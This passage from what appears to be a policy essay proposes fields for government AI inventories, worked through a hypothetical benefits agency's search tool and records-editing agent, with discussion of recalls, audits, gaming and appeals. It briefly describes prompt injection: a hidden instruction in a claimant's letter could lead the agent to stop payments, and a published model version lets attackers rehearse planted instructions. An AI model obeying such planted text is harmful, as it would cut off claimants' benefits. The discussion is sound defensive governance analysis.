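| Update cadence | Agency decides; one change in 12 months | Supplier decides, without notice; six known changes in 12 months |
| Scale of use | 1,000–9,999 answers a month | 10,000–99,999 edits a month |
| Affected people | Benefit claimants; money at stake | Benefit claimants; money at stake |
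| Fallback | Staff search files by hand; tried in May 2026 | Staff edit by hand and restore records from a log; never tried |
| Last verified | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 |

The original entry contained only the first row. From the other rows, a reader could work out that a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter might stop payments through the agent but not directly through the search tool. The reader could also ask why nobody has practised restoring records when there are more than 10,000 edits a month.

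Readers can also use the record to estimate how quickly it will go out of date. If the supplier keeps making six changes a year at random times, the model version recorded for the agent has a 22% chance of still being correct three months after the check. For the search tool, with one change a year, the chance is 78%.

### Three searches across many entries

Suppose a government had 1,000 entries in this form. A reader could then search for patterns that no single entry shows:

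1. **Which uses run a snapshot with a known fault?** This is the search that officials and reporters needed when the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The model field gives the list, and the core gives the office to call.
2. **Which systems change individuals' records without prior approval and have no tested fallback?** The autonomy, access, affected people and fallback fields identify them. An auditor with time for twenty inspections could start there.
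3. **Which entries did agencies last verify before the model's latest update?** This combines the last-verified date with the developer's change log. It shows which offices may be relying on tests of a model they no longer use.

The results would depend on how carefully agencies filled in the form. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 uses run the faulty snapshot, 10% of entries have no answer for the model, and 5% of the answers are wrong. The search would find about 34 of the 40. Officials could find another four by calling the 100 offices whose entries had no answer, which is far less work than calling all 1,000. About two would be missed because their entries named the wrong version. The search would therefore be a good way to begin a recall, but it couldn't prove that the recall was complete.

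### Help for attackers and competitors

Publishing the exact version of an openly available model, rather than a general description, lets an attacker download the same copy and practise on it until a planted instruction works. The exact version is also useful to security researchers, and an attacker can sometimes identify a model from its answers anyway, but publishing it is still a risk for an agency that hasn't yet fixed a known weakness. The agency could publish the model family at once and the exact version a few months later, while a central office uses its record of the current version to run recalls.

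Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that information filed with a government need not be public. (The lead author is Neel Guha, not the Shion Guha who compared national forms with Das.) Restricting access to the details of accounts and tools would make them much less useful to malicious outsiders. But a restricted central file listing what every agent in government can change would be a new target for theft. Each agency could instead keep its own details and give the central inventory only the name of the office that holds them.

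Restricting a field to auditors also has a democratic drawback, because the public then depends on auditors having the time and independence to read it. The kinds of access and their worst effects should therefore stay public even when the rest does not.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a supplier can log that it changed a system prompt on 3 June without publishing the prompt. Guha and colleagues mention a different commercial risk. In a study of petrol stations, compulsory price disclosure helped sellers coordinate and weakened competition. The proposed record has no prices, but a government that added them should consider that risk. Suppliers may still object to the triggers. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist the compliance costs, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of freedom to change a product quietly. The triggers are meant to limit that freedom, so its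 loss is a weak reason to drop them.

### The burden on agencies

The US form already has fields for an identifier, a responsible office and a stage of use. Adding the other eight fields to all 3,611 entries would require about 28,900 answers. With a core and modules, every entry would need four new answers: the model, the last-verified date and the two yes-or-no questions. If a third of the entries also needed the other six fields, the total would be about 21,700. That is only a quarter fewer, but half of the answers would be dates or yes-or-no answers.

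Typing in the entry is probably the smaller part of the work. Someone also has to ask the supplier about versions, compare the entry with the account's permissions and run the drills. A well-run agency should do most of this anyway before it lets software edit claimants' records. An agency that doesn't know what its agent's login can change has a security problem, even if it isn't required to report that information.

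Small agencies would struggle most. Guha and colleagues note that large agencies found it easier to comply with the original inventory order, and that US securities law sets lighter requirements for smaller companies. An inventory could reduce the work for small agencies without lowering its requirements. When 37 agencies use Microsoft Copilot, for example, the supplier or a central office could write one record of the product's models, tools and updates. Each agency would link to it and describe only its own settings and uses. A correction to the shared record would reach all 37 agencies.

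### Gaming and false precision

Any definition gives people a reason to stay just outside it. When the United States banned exports of its most powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed a slower chip that fell below the limit, as Guha and colleagues recount. The benefits agency could similarly avoid reporting access by having its agent write edits into a queue, having a second program copy them into the records, and claiming that the agent changes nothing. The form should therefore define access by its effects, including everything that follows from the agent's output before a person makes a further decision.

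Test sets have the same weakness, since a supplier that knows the agency's 200 files could tune its model to handle them. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but concede that this would only reduce the problem.

Organisations may also ignore the rules. Guha and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a US federal database or risk fines of thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55% of trials had broken the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that registration reduced misreporting by hedge funds, so a requirement can improve honesty in some settings.

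Even a small audit can catch careless reporting. If ten of an agency's 50 entries are wrong and an auditor checks five at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 69%. If the agency has falsified a single entry, the same check has only a 10% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore choose some entries by the possible consequences of the systems they describe, starting with systems that can change records by themselves.

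Exact answers can also look more reliable than they are. The "six known changes" in the records agent's entry are only those that the supplier announced or the agency detected. Two offices may count reviews differently, so their published percentages would not be comparable. Using tenfold bands, including dates and allowing "not measured" as an answer would help. It would also help to leave out an overall risk score, which would combine solid facts with guesses.

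### Whether the criteria for registration track risk

Guha and colleagues also doubt that registration rules would identify the right systems. They examined proposals to register models that have dangerous capabilities, exceed a certain size or amount of training computation, or are intended for sensitive fields such as law enforcement. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the potential for catastrophe, and better methods can give small models abilities that once required large ones. Further training, better prompts or new tools can also make a model more capable after a regulator has decided that it needn't be registered.

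Much of this argument supports keeping a record of the running system. The benefits agency's agent can stop payments because its login allows it to, which a criterion based on model size would not capture. Requiring an update to the record whenever tools or permissions change also addresses Guha and colleagues' concern about changes after deployment.

Their criticism of rules based on the field of use is harder to answer. A broad definition of AI takes in harmless software, and a narrow one leaves out simple tools with serious effects. Avola, a rule engine studied in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the second problem. It applies written legal rules to an applicant's data, and caseworkers in one Dutch city use it when deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city lists it as high-risk. Under OMB's 2024 guidance,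 software that only follows rules written by people is not AI, so a US agency would not have had to list it.

Canada's register has a similar gap. The immigration department has used a system called Chinook in processing visa and permit applications, but Das and colleagues found no system by that name in the register. The department may have listed it under another name.

If a government asked the two yes-or-no questions about all software, they would cover Avola and Chinook, but also payroll programs and many spreadsheets. Guha and colleagues warn that too many registrations can overwhelm the officials who have to check them. No criterion avoids both omissions and excess registrations, so a government would still need complaints and incident reports to find harmful systems that its inventory misses. The inventory can make those reports more useful by giving each system a common name, which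 Guha and colleagues note regulators need to recognise when several incidents involve the same system.

### Technical facts and institutional facts

A different criticism is that inventories already pay too much attention to technology. Das and colleagues' study of Canada's register argues that it presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than as "contestable decision-making". Entries seldom show how someone affected could object, and they also lack information on training and on disagreement with outputs. When an entry omits a tool's uncertainty, front-line staff still have to deal with it, and there is no public account of how they do so.

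Das and colleagues point out that the entry for SSAName3, the border agency's search tool, doesn't show whether officers treat its flags as advice, as a mandatory reason for further screening or as an informal hint. A traveller stopped at the border would learn far more from knowing this than from knowing the model version. If an agency has only a few hours for each entry, adding technical fields could leave less time to record the information that would help the traveller object.

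In the Dutch study, De Troya's team asked eight people who might use one entry what it leaves out. Four were city staff, two were from a municipal ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints, and two were from civil society organisations. Six of them took part in three-hour workshops, where they added missing people, institutions and questions to a large printed map of Avola and its oversight. The researchers then used a method from safety engineering, in which they listed the losses to prevent, mapped who controls what, identified actions that could be unsafe, and worked out how a loss might follow.

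Their scenarios begin with an applicant whose official data are out of date, so Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts. The caseworker makes the final decision, but may trust a tool that "implements the law", and has to justify any departure from its recommendation in writing. The applicant loses a benefit and complains, and the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody analyses complaints together, the developer may never learn of a repeated error.

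The city's entry stated that the caseworker makes the final decision and that the city had completed two impact assessments, on data protection and fundamental rights. It gave neither the findings nor the names of those involved. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and found no evidence of violations. But the entry did not show that officials had left one of the assessment's questions unanswered. Where the form asked how the city measured errors, they had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

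This was a small study of one tool, and no claimants or caseworkers took part. The scenarios describe what could happen rather than harm the researchers observed, and some details came from internal documents rather than the workshops. The study is still good evidence that well-informed readers can find an entry inadequate in ways that a list of technical fields would not fix. For Avola, an error count and a clear route for complaints would be more useful than a precise software version.

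Besides asking about institutions, the civil society staff wanted to know what type of algorithm Avola uses, which features of an applicant it considers, and whether the impact assessments still applied to the version in use. The ombudsman's staff cared more about how the system affects citizens than about how it works, and one of them said the register gives an "illusion of explanatory power".

The two demands therefore compete for staff time, but they don't conflict. No one can rely on an assessment of an old version to judge the current one, and knowing the version number is of little use to someone who has no way to challenge the result. Autonomy belongs to both groups, because it concerns a software setting and also what a caseworker may refuse to do. Canada's register is also less technical than the criticism suggests, because it has no fields for versions, permissions or updates.

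Where a system plays a part in decisions about individuals, the human involvement and appeals modules should be compulsory. If an agency can't complete everything at once, it should start with the route for appeals when people make each decision with the help of a score or a set of rules. For software that edits records by itself, access and autonomy are at least as urgent. The benefits agency might add these rows for its two systems:

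| Field | Search tool | Records agent |
|---|---|---|
| What staff do with the output | Often paste summaries into decision letters; no time set aside to check the file | Check 22% of edits the next day |
| Can they disagree? | Yes, without giving a reason | Yes; they can reverse an edit themselves |
| How a claimant finds out | The letter doesn't mention the tool | A notice lists each change and how to correct it |
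| Known errors | Not measured | 31 edits reversed in October |
| Version covered by the last impact assessment | The current one | The one before last |

These rows show that the search tool's mistakes can reach claimants in official letters, that nobody counts them, and that claimants have no reason to suspect that a machine was involved. The technical fields alone made the search tool look safer than the agent. The agent can cause more harm, but the agency is more likely to hear about the agent's mistakes. An assessor with both sets of answers would ask the agency to have someone check the search tool's summaries before they go into letters, and to require approval before the agent changes a claim's status.
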